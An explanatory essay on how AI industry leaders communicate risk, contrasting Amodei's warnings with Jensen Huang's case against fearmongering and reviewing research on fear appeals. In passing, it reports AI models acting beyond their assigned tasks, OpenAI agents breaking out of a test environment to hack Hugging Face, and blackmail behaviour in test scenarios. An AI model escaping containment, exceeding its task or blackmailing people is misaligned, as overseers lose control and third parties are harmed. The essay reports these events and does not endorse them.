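# Public Warnings About AI Capabilities: Whether They Cause Harmful Fear, and How Industry Leaders Communicate Risk

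## What counts as a warning about AI, and who gives them

Since 2023, the heads of several artificial intelligence (AI) companies have told the public that their own systems are becoming dangerous. Some of them, most prominently Dario Amodei of Anthropic, say that keeping quiet would be dishonest. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, thinks much of this talk frightens people needlessly. He told a conference panel in March 2026 that "warning is good, scaring is less good," according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia's Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026).

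The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can then converse, write software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. Models doing such tasks are called agents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable models. Few industries talk about their own products the way AI companies do. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, remarked on how odd it was to hear executives ask for tighter rules on a technology that many of them were "furiously racing to build".

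### Four kinds of statement

A capability warning is a public statement that an AI system can, or soon will be able to, do something dangerous. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports one that Amodei gave on 12 September 2026. He said that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of seizing control of the internet, unless developers put more time into safeguards. Anyone who later judges whether he was right will need to consider both the time span and the condition.

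A harm forecast is a stronger claim than a capability warning, because it says that AI will lead to a damaging event, such as mass job loss or human extinction. *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026) reports a forecast from people in the industry that AI could exterminate humanity within the decade. Testers can often check a capability warning fairly soon by setting the system the task under controlled conditions. A harm forecast comes true only if someone, or the system itself, also uses the ability, defences fail and the damage spreads, so the only real test is to wait for the date. The word "could" makes testing harder still, since "could within the decade" is consistent with any probability above zero. Much of the prediction about AI in circulation has this form and is hard to score.

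A call for policy asks governments or companies to act. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence, until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Turning Point USA, a conservative campaign group, counted more than 29,000 signatures, including those of Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the former US national security adviser Susan Rice. Someone who believes all the warnings about AI's capabilities may still think a prohibition is unwise.

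Another kind of statement is the product announcement, which presents a technology's power as a reason to buy it. One example is Huang's keynote at Nvidia's own conference in March 2026, before nearly 20,000 people. Goldman (2026), in *Nvidia just forecast $1 trillion in AI demand*, took her headline from the keynote's sales outlook. Product announcements can be hard to distinguish from capability warnings. A company may warn that criminals could use its model to find flaws in software and, on the same day, promote that ability to banks.

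### How a warning reaches the public

Amodei has twice used the long essay. "The Adolescence of Technology", published on 26 January 2026, runs to 38 pages by the count in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026). He wrote it "to jolt people awake", as quoted by Futurism, but it also rejects AI "doomerism", which he thinks peaked in 2023 and 2024 and often relied on exaggerated language. The full essay covers remedies as well as dangers, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, judged the remedies the better reason to read it. Most people presumably encountered the essay through news coverage instead. Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026) puts the danger in its title and reports only well down the page that Amodei expects humanity to come through, but only if AI leaders and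 governments are candid and take the threats more seriously.

Interviews reach people who would never read an essay, but they leave out more of a warning's detail. Amodei spoke to CBS News on the same September weekend that he gave his agent-swarm warning and called for a slowdown in AI development. CBS quoted him in the titles of two stories, *"For too long the industry lied" about AI risks* (2026) and *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a "warning sign that ..."* (2026). Veiga's Associated Press report kept the warning's "unless" condition in its second paragraph. ABC7 Los Angeles ran the same report as *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), but its page title credits the warnings to the chief executives of both OpenAI and Anthropic. A day later, the summary line of Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) left out the agents, the time span and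 the condition, and reported that Amodei warned AI could wipe out humanity and Huang called it nonsense.

Testimony to a legislature leaves a public record, and legislators can press the witness. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023, "I think if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong." His next sentence was about working with the government to prevent that. Roose printed both sentences, though the first is easier to repeat alone.

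Frontier developers also publish safety reports with new models, often called "system cards", which describe what testers found, including behaviour the company did not want. These reports are long and technical, so what the public hears depends largely on which findings a company promotes. In a passage of his January essay that Lockwood reproduced, Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic had "broadcasted model behaviors more loudly" when they were especially worrying, and gave a tendency to engage in blackmail as an example. That behaviour appeared in scenarios the testers had invented, a detail people can easily leave out when they repeat the story.

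Incident reports are better supported because they describe things that have happened. Veiga's article lists several. Anthropic reported in 2025 that hackers, very likely from a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used its AI in an attack on about 30 companies and government agencies. In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that some of their models had acted on their own, beyond their assigned tasks.

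Companies sometimes warn about a model by restricting its release, announcing it but withholding it from general use because of what it might do. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic did it with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Resignations can also serve as warnings. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about AI's dangers, and two former Anthropic safety researchers made their resignations public a few days before Amodei's September interview.

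### The Statement on AI Risk, May 2023

Joint statements leave out detail so that more people will sign them. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the best known on 30 May 2023, a 22-word sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Extinction is one form of existential risk, a term that also covers a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

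The sentence fits none of the four kinds well. It describes no dangerous ability and gives no probability or date. It comes closest to a call for policy, but it proposes no policy. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that the organisers deliberately avoided "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because it would have diluted the message and divided people who shared only a general concern. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. In that preamble, on the page *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center for AI Safety explained that experts found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that the sentence should make it easier.

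More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the statement. They included Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, as well as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, had not signed, and neither had Meta's leaders, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The center confirmed signatories by email or personal contact. Hendrycks described the event as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had previously expressed such worries only in private.

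The center's press release changed the message before any journalist reported it. Its heading, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", turned a ranking of priorities into a comparison of dangers. Roose's headline stated outright that AI posed the risk. Michigan Public (2023), carrying a segment from the US broadcaster NPR, introduced the statement as a warning that AI "poses an existential threat to humanity".

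The security expert Bruce Schneier, one of the signatories, was taken aback. Two days later he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the sentence as grouping AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as something to take seriously without panic. But he admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction". That seems right, because although the headlines were stronger than the text, the center's statement did use the word. Another signatory read the sentence even more loosely, telling Fast Company that it sounds true even if one thinks the problem is "sorta under control". So the 350 signatures are good evidence that many experts thought the subject deserved attention, but rather poor evidence of how likely any of them thought extinction was.

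Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, shared the statement and said his government was looking at it very carefully. But the Los Angeles Times article *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) quoted the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz, who called the center's funding opaque and wondered whether the campaign was connected to AI executives' requests for regulation. Two months earlier, the newspaper's columnist Brian Merchant had argued that "apocalyptic doomsaying" served Altman's marketing.

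Other objections were scientific. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, in *Existential Risk?*, said he respected many of the signatories but asked for a conversation about realistic risks instead. Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan supposed that most signatories themselves thought runaway AI was some way off, and concluded that more urgent harms, such as inequality and abuse by governments and companies, should get more weight. Schneier quoted this passage with approval. Some sceptics told Roose that the technology was too immature to threaten humanity. Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosures in July 2026 have weakened that last objection the most, although a model that exceeds its instructions is still far from causing extinction.

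### The speakers and what they sell

Press accounts tend to sort the speakers into camps. *Doomers and boosters* (eNCA, 2026), a report from the news agency AFP, divides them into "doomers" (a usually dismissive word for people who expect AI to cause catastrophe), accelerationists who want to build faster, and a cautious middle. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) instead describes a range of competing voices, which is more accurate because several of the people involved don't fit well into any camp.

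**Jensen Huang** runs Nvidia, which makes chips for the data centres where companies train and run AI models. He profits when AI use grows, whichever company makes the models. He also sells to the people he criticises. Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026) describes Nvidia as a major partner and supplier to both Anthropic and OpenAI.

**Dario Amodei** left OpenAI because he felt it did not take AI's dangers seriously enough, and co-founded Anthropic, which sells access to its Claude models. In September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. His critics say it is hypocritical to warn about AI while releasing some of the most advanced models.

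**Sam Altman** leads OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He signed the 2023 statement and supported government licensing for makers of the largest models. Later that year he survived an attempt by safety-minded colleagues to remove him. eNCA puts him in the middle camp because he speaks of AI's dangers while accelerating its development and staying close to the White House.

**Elon Musk** was OpenAI's first investor and one of the backers who feared what Google would do with AI if it developed the technology first. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. He was soon reported to be backing a rival to ChatGPT, and his company xAI now sells the chatbot Grok. Two xAI co-founders, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, signed the May 2023 statement.

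The critics outside these companies also disagree with one another. Hinton and Bengio led the warnings in the months after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, organised its pause letter. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. LeCun has for years called such fears overblown. Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher, objects that talk of rogue AI comes from the same people who have invested billions in building AI.

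People who work outside frontier developers can still have money at stake. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in technology companies, opposes regulation and pays for political committees that support AI's growth. He and his allies accuse the doomers of acting as a front for companies that want rules to crush their rivals. Anthropic has been raising funds to match that political spending.

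### Chronology

- **30 May 2023:** The Center for AI Safety publishes the Statement on AI Risk.
- **October 2024:** Amodei publishes "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay on AI's possible benefits.
- **October 2025:** Hinton, Bengio and thousands of others sign the Statement on Superintelligence.
- **26 January 2026:** Amodei publishes "The Adolescence of Technology".
- **19 March 2026:** Bloomberg Law reports Huang's advice to warn people without scaring them.
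- **April 2026:** Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and restricts access to it.
- **2 May 2026:** Ma (2026) reports Huang's view that people who predict an AI apocalypse mean to help but that their predictions will backfire.
- **July 2026:** Anthropic and OpenAI disclose that their models have acted on their own.
- **23 July 2026:** Axios publishes an interview in which Huang dismisses the end of humanity as "complete nonsense".
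- **12 September 2026:** Amodei warns of agent swarms and calls for a slowdown.
- **September 2026:** Huang calls extinction predictions irresponsible and unscientific in CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026).
- **21 September 2026:** Hong (2026), in *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons*, reports that Huang puts the chance of an AI doomsday at 0%.

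## Jensen Huang's argument for calm communication

Huang has made his argument in brief remarks in interviews and on conference stages, usually in reply to a question. The mildest and most complete version is his answer at Nvidia's conference in March 2026, which included his line about warning and scaring.

### The question about Anthropic

Huang was interviewed on the technology podcast All-In (*Jensen Huang LIVE*, 2026) after Anthropic had fallen out with the Pentagon over a contract. One host thought the dispute had added to the public's fear and mistrust of AI, and asked what Huang would have told Amodei's team to do differently if he had been in Anthropic's boardroom.

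Huang first praised Anthropic, saying that Nvidia uses a lot of its technology, that he admired its focus on safety, and that its wish to warn people was "really terrific". He then asked for more humility, since nobody can completely predict the future. He said that catastrophic claims without evidence "could be more damaging than people think" because the public has started listening to technology leaders. He didn't mention the contract, so his advice was about how Anthropic talks in general.

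Huang had explained why fear worries him a minute or so earlier, when answering a question about AI laws. He thinks the greatest national security risk from AI is that other countries will adopt it while Americans are "so angry at it or afraid of it" that their own industries hold back. He had made the same case three months before at an event at CSIS, a Washington think tank. In the transcript, *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), he guessed that 80% of people in China would expect AI to do more good than harm, and that the figures would be reversed in the United States. He cited electricity as a precedent, saying that Britain invented it but America put it to use faster and more widely.

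### The argument in six steps

Huang's scattered remarks fit together as follows, in about the strongest form they allow:

1. Warning people about what AI can do is legitimate.
2. Most of what the public now hears about AI's dangers frightens people more than it informs them.
3. Frightened people and companies invest less in AI, use it less, and avoid careers in which the country will need them.
4. This makes the country weaker and AI less safe, because rival countries go on adopting the technology and because investment pays for safety as well as for new abilities.
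5. The direst claims have no scientific support.
6. Industry leaders should therefore keep to facts, put engineers to work on safety and rely on existing law.

Huang stated the first premise in March and again in July. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang calls the AI jobs panic 'complete nonsense'* quotes him telling Axios that "it's fine to warn people" but "absolutely inappropriate to make things up".

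The second premise comes from the No Priors podcast in January 2026. Gizmodo's *Jensen Huang Is Begging You to Stop Being So Negative About AI* reports his complaint that "90% of the messaging" was about pessimism and the end of the world. He cited no count and presumably meant "most". The premise is more plausible as a claim about what reaches people than about what speakers say, because coverage often leaves out the remedies speakers propose, as it did with Amodei's January essay. When the moderator in Washington asked Huang about his remark that China was winning the AI race, he complained that the headline had left out "the disclaimer part", but he has been slower to allow for such omissions in coverage of Amodei.

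Huang developed the third premise over several months. In January he said that fear was deterring investment. In March and July he talked about companies and workers too scared to use AI. In April he discussed careers in an interview with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank. Ma (2026), in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'*, quotes him saying it would be "hurtful" to talk graduates out of software engineering if the country then needed more engineers than ever. By September he was worried that young people might not go to college at all, according to Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*. Surveys and spending figures could test all of these claims, but Huang mostly just asserted them.

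Huang's fourth premise includes the surprising claim that money makes AI safer. Gizmodo objected in January that he had not explained how, which was fair at the time. He offered an explanation in September, in an interview with Ezra Klein for a New York Times podcast. He said Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification, meaning checks that a design works, and 20% into the design itself, whereas most AI labs put 80% into capability. Dina (2026) reports in *Don't ship the product* that Huang expects the labs' balance to reverse and the computing power they use for evaluation to grow perhaps tenfold. Investment would help pay for that. But by Huang's figures, a typical lab now spends at most 20 cents of each dollar on checking, so extra money mostly buys more capability until the balance changes, and worry about accidents may help change it.

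Huang has also compared AI with cars, which became safer as they advanced. He made the comparison at a G20 event in early September, where he urged governments to regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" rather than "hypothetical, theoretical" harm (Hong, 2026, *Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI doomerism*). But in the United States, cars became safer partly because of federal standards that followed a public outcry in the 1960s.

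The argument depends mostly on the fifth premise. If a catastrophe were even modestly likely, preventing it would be worth losing some investment. In March Huang said there was "no evidence" for the extreme claims, and in September he told Klein that Hinton's estimate of the risk was "not grounded on science". His conclusion also requires an unstated assumption that leaders should not talk publicly about a danger until science supports it. This is a sensible rule for harms that build up slowly, since people can see the first cases and respond, but it works less well for a danger whose first clear evidence might be the disaster itself.

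In April, Jensen Huang said leaders should stick to "talking about the facts". He told CBS in September that AI companies should devote engineers to safety and verification, and that they should be held accountable under existing law before legislators write new rules. It is less clear how much regulation he would accept. In a June interview published by Fortune (2026), he said some government regulation and safety standards were needed, and in September he supported third-party safety auditors.

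The six steps leave out Huang's suspicion of the warners' motives because the argument is stronger without it. Whether someone is sincere or self-interested doesn't settle whether their warning is right or needlessly frightening. Ignoring interested parties would also hurt Huang as much as anyone, since he sells more chips when more people use AI.

### A job's task and its purpose

Huang answers forecasts of mass unemployment by separating a job's tasks from its purpose. His usual example is radiology. He told the Washington audience that some years ago a leading AI scientist predicted that all radiologists would lose their jobs within five years, and advised people not to enter the profession. He did not name the scientist then, but in September he criticised Hinton by name for the same advice. Huang said that AI has since spread through radiology and that there are more radiologists than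 before. Studying scans is one of their tasks, while the purpose of the job is to diagnose disease, and a radiologist who reads scans faster can see more patients.

Huang says the same of his own staff. Nvidia has given AI assistants to all its engineers, and they are "busier than ever". A financial analyst's task is to work on spreadsheets, and the purpose of the job is to give good advice.

In April Huang added that people who expect programming jobs to disappear assume the world wants a fixed amount of code, such as a billion lines a day, while he thinks it needs a trillion. Ma compares this with the Jevons paradox, the observation that greater efficiency can increase consumption. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo Global Management, uses the paradox to predict that AI will create more jobs than it removes. He points out that Britain burned more coal after steam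 engines began to use it more efficiently.

Whether Huang's reasoning holds depends on how much demand for code grows. The number of engineers a country needs is its demand for code divided by the amount each engineer produces. If demand rises a thousandfold, as in Huang's example, and AI makes each engineer a thousand times as productive, employment stays the same. If productivity rises by more than that, employment falls. Neither Huang's distinction nor Slok's paradox shows which will happen.

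Machines can also take over a job's purpose. The purpose of a call-centre worker's job is to help customers, yet Huang conceded in July that this work is "very likely to be highly automated", though he maintained that the judgement around it would stay human. He had already said in Washington that some jobs will become obsolete. The distinction protects workers less as AI becomes able to do more, and Huang expects it to do a great deal. Axios' *Behind the Curtain — Jensen vs. Dario* (2025) reported that he and Amodei disagreed over jobs but agreed that AI would soon be smarter than humans.

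Huang's numbers also need some care. In July he said that in recent years the number of radiologists had risen by about 20%, paralegals by around 10% and manufacturing jobs by some 50%. The manufacturing figure is not believable for the whole American sector, which employs more than 12 million people, so he may have meant the plants that supply data centres. He also called the claim that AI would destroy half of American jobs "complete nonsense", but Amodei's forecast, as Ma gives it, is that AI could eliminate roughly half of entry-level white-collar jobs, a far smaller group. Huang had come closer to that forecast in April, when he spoke of new graduates' jobs.

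### How his position hardened

On the No Priors podcast in January, Huang said it was "too simplistic" to dismiss either the pessimists or the optimists. Slashdot's *Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'* (2026), which excerpts Business Insider, includes that remark and a much harsher one, that company heads who ask governments for regulation have "clearly deeply conflicted" intentions. According to Gizmodo, he also asked why they wanted rules "to suffocate startups". He therefore doubted the warners' motives from the start of the year, and his praise for Anthropic in March looks like the exception.

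His language became sharper in April. On a podcast about chip exports, the host Dwarkesh Patel cited Amodei's comparison of AI to enriched uranium, and Huang called it "lunacy". The National's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang blames CEOs with 'God complex' for AI stigma* (2026) recounts this dispute and the think tank interview a few weeks later. Asked there about a growing stigma around AI, Huang blamed chief executives "like me" who come to believe that they know everything. He called it "ridiculous" to scare people into believing that AI would threaten humanity's existence or destroy democracy, but said that those who gave such warnings were trying to help.

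In July, in Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026), Huang asked policymakers in the Trump administration to consult more than "one or two" chief executives and not to restrict AI because of "science fiction". In the same interview, he said that scaring workers and companies away from AI was a greater danger than the predicted catastrophes. The News International's *Huang says AI warnings are 'scaring' the public* (2026) summarised his view: the warnings had done their job and it was time for a different conversation. If that summary is fair, he thought the earlier warnings had been of some use. But he also said that people theorise about catastrophe because it "makes them sound smart".

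Huang was least charitable in September. At a Goldman Sachs conference on September 10, he said there was so much talk about cybersecurity because companies were about to launch products. "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked, according to Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. That same week, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, writing that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade and that this was not a marketing stunt. In the CBS interview that followed, Huang said he did not know the motives of the people giving such warnings, but that they "must be doing it for ulterior reasons". He then told Klein that Hinton was "irresponsible" and that the doomers' track record was "literally horrible". Ruberry (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'*, reported those remarks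 alongside the warnings that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were giving the United Nations at the time.

Huang's argument changed partly because he was responding to new events. Amodei had by then called for a slowdown, and more than 1,300 employees of AI labs had signed a letter about the pressure on their companies not to slow down alone. OpenAI's agents had also broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and that Nvidia now owns.

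Huang also became stricter with the AI companies than he had been in January or March. He told Klein that they should not ship products before they were ready. If they could not contain their experiments, he said, "we have to shut the labs down". TechSpot's *Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut down* (2026) quotes him adding that a company that let such a system out could face civil or even criminal liability.

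### Is the argument consistent?

Huang's "0%" is narrower than some retellings suggest. He told CBS that the world would not end in 2030, but the summary line of Hong's September article applied the figure to an AI doomsday in general. Huang's claim is still a forecast, and a more confident one than Hinton's 10 to 20% chance that AI causes societal collapse. Hinton had admitted in August that estimates like his amount to a "wild guess", since there is too little evidence to calculate a precise probability. Huang could fairly hold that against him, but the same lack of evidence also undermines a forecast of zero, and in March Huang himself asked for humility about the future.

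In Huang's defence, people often say "0%" to mean "too unlikely to plan for". They say it about all sorts of imagined disasters without researching them first, and it seems reasonable to expect whoever predicts a disaster to provide the evidence. But rounding to zero matters when the stakes are this high. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people means eight million expected deaths, while a one-in-a-billion chance means eight. Huang could reply that the same arithmetic makes any invented probability look urgent. He would be right, and that is a good reason to demand evidence, but it doesn't justify being certain that the risk is zero.

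He also told Klein that there had been "enough predictions", but he makes many himself. In July he predicted that a trillion AI agents would run at once, that useful robots would arrive in perhaps three to four years, and that an AI bubble probably would not burst for five years. His best answer is that investors can check dated business forecasts. People can check Amodei's warning about agent swarms the same way, because it gave a timeframe of six to twelve months.

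A second difficulty is Huang's remark to CBS that "we should go as fast as we can, but not faster than we should". He thereby grants that developers can go too fast, and Amodei's complaint is that they are doing so now. The two men agree that there is a limit but disagree about where it lies and who should enforce it. Huang leaves it to each company, saying that "these are companies with agency" and that nobody is forcing them to launch untested products. His position deals well with a company's responsibility for its own releases, but it does not address the lab employees' complaint, because a company that holds back its own model cannot make a rival do the same.

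Companies could agree to slow down together, but that might break antitrust law. According to Dina, Huang told Klein that, in his experience, no company head had previously asked to be excused from antitrust or product liability rules in order to slow down. His suspicion of these requests is reasonable, since an agreement among competitors to do less can benefit them as well as the public. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI already face an antitrust lawsuit over an agreement to slow development. But if existing law deters the labs from slowing down together, telling them to rely on it does not solve the employees' problem.

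Huang has a good reply to the narrower charge that he has conceded the warners' case. Any engineer accepts that a product can be released too early, and a car maker can accept this without thinking that cars threaten humanity. His line about shutting down the labs is best read as a challenge. If the labs cannot contain their systems, they should stop, and if they carry on, they presumably think they can contain them and should say so. That challenge is hard to answer, but it does not account for the possibility that containment usually works, sometimes fails, and gets harder as models improve. Huang described the Hugging Face break-in as two engineering problems: containment, which means isolating agents properly during tests, and alignment, by which he meant telling software which ways of reaching its goal are off limits. Much of his disagreement with Hinton is about whether ordinary engineering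 can solve alignment.

It is also hard to tell whether Huang objects to what the warners say or to how they say it. The most coherent reading is that he accepts capability warnings if people give them calmly, but rejects the direst forecasts of harm regardless of tone. In March, he wanted leaders to be "more moderate" and "more balanced", which seemed to mean that Amodei could satisfy him by saying the same things more quietly. But he would hardly welcome even a calm forecast of extinction, because he has called the idea nonsense.

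His Goldman Sachs remarks do not fit this reading. The warning that AI can help attackers break into computers is about capabilities and is backed by real incidents, yet he attributed such talk to salesmanship. Eighteen days later, Nvidia launched its own safety platform. One part confines AI agents to isolated environments, and another runs on separate Nvidia processors and can quarantine a straying agent within milliseconds. Justin Boitano, a company vice president, said the platform could have stopped the Hugging Face breach. By the reasoning Huang used at Goldman Sachs, Nvidia was creating demand by creating a problem. It is fairer to say that the problem exists and that several companies, including Nvidia, sell remedies for it. The launch is also a decent example of the communication he recommends, because it addressed a specific failure and proposed a fix.

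Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that he believes Huang is a genuine optimist but is also "talking his own book". Gordon thought Huang would be more credible if he spent more time on other people's fears and explained why they should be less afraid.

### Who agrees with him

Brad Gerstner, a technology investor in the March recording, agreed with Huang and said he would nominate him to speak for the industry. He put AI's popularity in the United States at 17% and compared AI with nuclear power, saying that China is building 100 reactors and America none. Gerstner wants companies to "get together" and be more proactive, which sounds like a public relations campaign, whereas Huang was asking leaders to speak more carefully. The nuclear comparison supports Huang's third premise, because fear did help hold that industry back. However, much of that fear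 followed the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and calmer statements from executives could not have dispelled it.

Slok shares Huang's optimism about jobs, but his argument is economic and has no bearing on extinction or on what executives should say in public. LeCun has been calling fears of extinction overblown for much longer than Huang has. He also has a technical reason for calm that Huang lacks, because he doubts that large language models can reach human-level intelligence, while Huang expects machines smarter than people soon. Ng, like Huang, wants the conversation to be about realistic risks, though he spoke respectfully of many who signed the 2023 statement. Andreessen shares Huang's suspicion of the motives of those who issue warnings, but is more hostile to regulation than Huang, who has accepted some safety standards and outside auditors.

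Huang's most powerful ally is President Donald Trump, who wrote in September that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "a HOAX". Huang is less dismissive of safety concerns in general. He told CBS that they were legitimate, and he said in Nvidia's announcement of its safety platform that society would realise AI's potential only "if we solve AI safety".

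## The difference between warning people and scaring them

Huang accepts warnings but objects to scaring people, and he has only hinted at the difference. Hong reports that Huang told CBS in September that "scaring people is unnecessary". A more exact definition of scaremongering is raising fear beyond what the evidence supports, or raising it without helping people to respond, even if the warning is accurate.

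### Four tests of a fair warning

A warning is fair to its audience if it meets four tests:

1. The speaker gives evidence that the public, or at least independent experts, can check.
2. The speaker says how likely the danger is and by what date.
3. The speaker explains the mechanism, meaning the steps by which the harm would happen.
4. The speaker gives efficacy information, meaning what people can do about the danger and whether it works.

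A good hurricane warning passes all four tests. Forecasters publish their satellite images, give the chance and hour of landfall, explain which streets the sea will flood, and tell residents where to go. The first three tests help listeners decide how much to believe a speaker, which matters a great deal with AI because the people who know most about the systems also sell them. The fourth affects whether believing the warning helps anyone.

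AI warnings will rarely do as well. There are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, and evidence that a model can help make a pathogen might itself help somebody make one. Speakers can partly address these problems by giving a rough range instead of a precise probability, and by showing sensitive evidence to outside testers. Some warnings are worth giving even though they fail one of the tests. But if a warning fails all four, the audience has little except the speaker's reputation to judge it by.

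None of the tests concerns tone. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) recalls an alarming warning from Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets. Boisjoly told his managers in a memo that a problem with the seals could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". Six months later, in January 1986, the forecast for launch day was below freezing, and he and his colleagues argued for hours that it was too dangerous to fly. They had data, a date, a mechanism and a remedy, which was to wait. NASA's managers told the inquiry that they aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers at the agency put the risk at about one in 100. The shuttle exploded after launch and all seven crew members died.

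A calm statement can also fail every test. "We cannot rule out that AI will end civilisation" is moderate in tone, but it contains no evidence, probability, mechanism or remedy. Leaders could be "more moderate", as Huang asked them to be in March, without telling the public anything it could check or use.

### Research on fear appeals

Psychologists have studied frightening messages for more than sixty years, mostly in public health. They use the term "fear appeal" for a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat. An anti-smoking advertisement that shows a diseased lung is one example.

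In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte published the extended parallel process model, a widely used theory of how people respond to fear appeals. It holds that they weigh the threat against their ability to deal with it. The threat seems greater if it is severe and likely to affect them. They judge their ability to deal with it by whether the recommended response works (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* explains that people who perceive a serious threat and a good response try to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated, while those who perceive the threat but no good response try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, playing it down or rejecting the message.

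The model predicts that many people who hear that AI may kill everyone by 2030, but hear of no remedy, will turn away from the warning, perhaps by deciding that it is all hype. Others may stay off chatbots or out of computer science, as Huang fears, because that is one of the few responses an ordinary person can fully control. Adding a better remedy to the warning might help in both cases.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) and *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) test the theory by pooling the results of many experiments. Both meta-analyses compare people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none. The effects below are in standard deviations, and a positive number means that people moved in the direction the message recommended.

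| | Tannenbaum and colleagues | Bigsby and Albarracín |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 248 samples, 27,372 people | 158 comparisons, 19,736 people |
| Outcomes | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour | Intentions and behaviour |
| Overall effect | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| With efficacy information | 0.43 (either kind) | 0.35 (response efficacy) |
| Without it | About 0.2 | 0.18 |

An effect of 0.3 is modest. The average person who saw the frightening message ended up further in the recommended direction than about 62% of those who did not. Messages without efficacy information still worked a little on average, contrary to the theory's most pessimistic prediction, that they would backfire. Bigsby and Albarracín also found that telling people the remedy works helped, but assuring them that they could carry it out made no difference.

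The agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because they share an author and the later one started from the earlier one's list of experiments. Most of the evidence on efficacy also comes from comparing separate experiments, which may differ in other ways. Only 15 of the 84 papers in the 2022 analysis varied both fear and efficacy information within a single experiment. Researchers still argue about whether fear appeals work at all, although *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a general consensus that telling people how to cope with a threat helps.

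Tannenbaum and colleagues report the finding most relevant to Huang's complaint. In the 21 samples that allowed a proper comparison, highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones. The difference was −0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.24. That interval is wide enough to include a fair-sized benefit or harm, but the result doesn't support the idea that more fear will bring more action.

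These results may not apply to AI. About 80% of the messages in the 2022 analysis were about health, and roughly half of the samples consisted of people aged 18 to 22. The category most like AI, messages about the environment or society, had an effect of only 0.06. Messages about dental hygiene, which people can act on alone, had an effect almost as small, at 0.10, so the need for collective action may not explain the weak result.

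Intentions are also easier to change than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one that measured what people did. In that experiment, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people got vaccinated. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* cites the psychologists Schwarz and Clore for the broader point that knowing someone is afraid does not tell you what they will do. This should trouble Huang as well as the people he criticises, since his argument depends on fear of AI changing what workers and companies do.

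Another problem is that these experiments measure a message's success by whether people do what it recommends. AI warnings often recommend nothing to the individual, so there is no obvious way to score them. The experiments were also not designed to find out whether frightened people sleep badly or give up promising careers. We can therefore learn a fair amount from them about the good a warning can do, but much less about the harm.

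### When a warning is worth its cost

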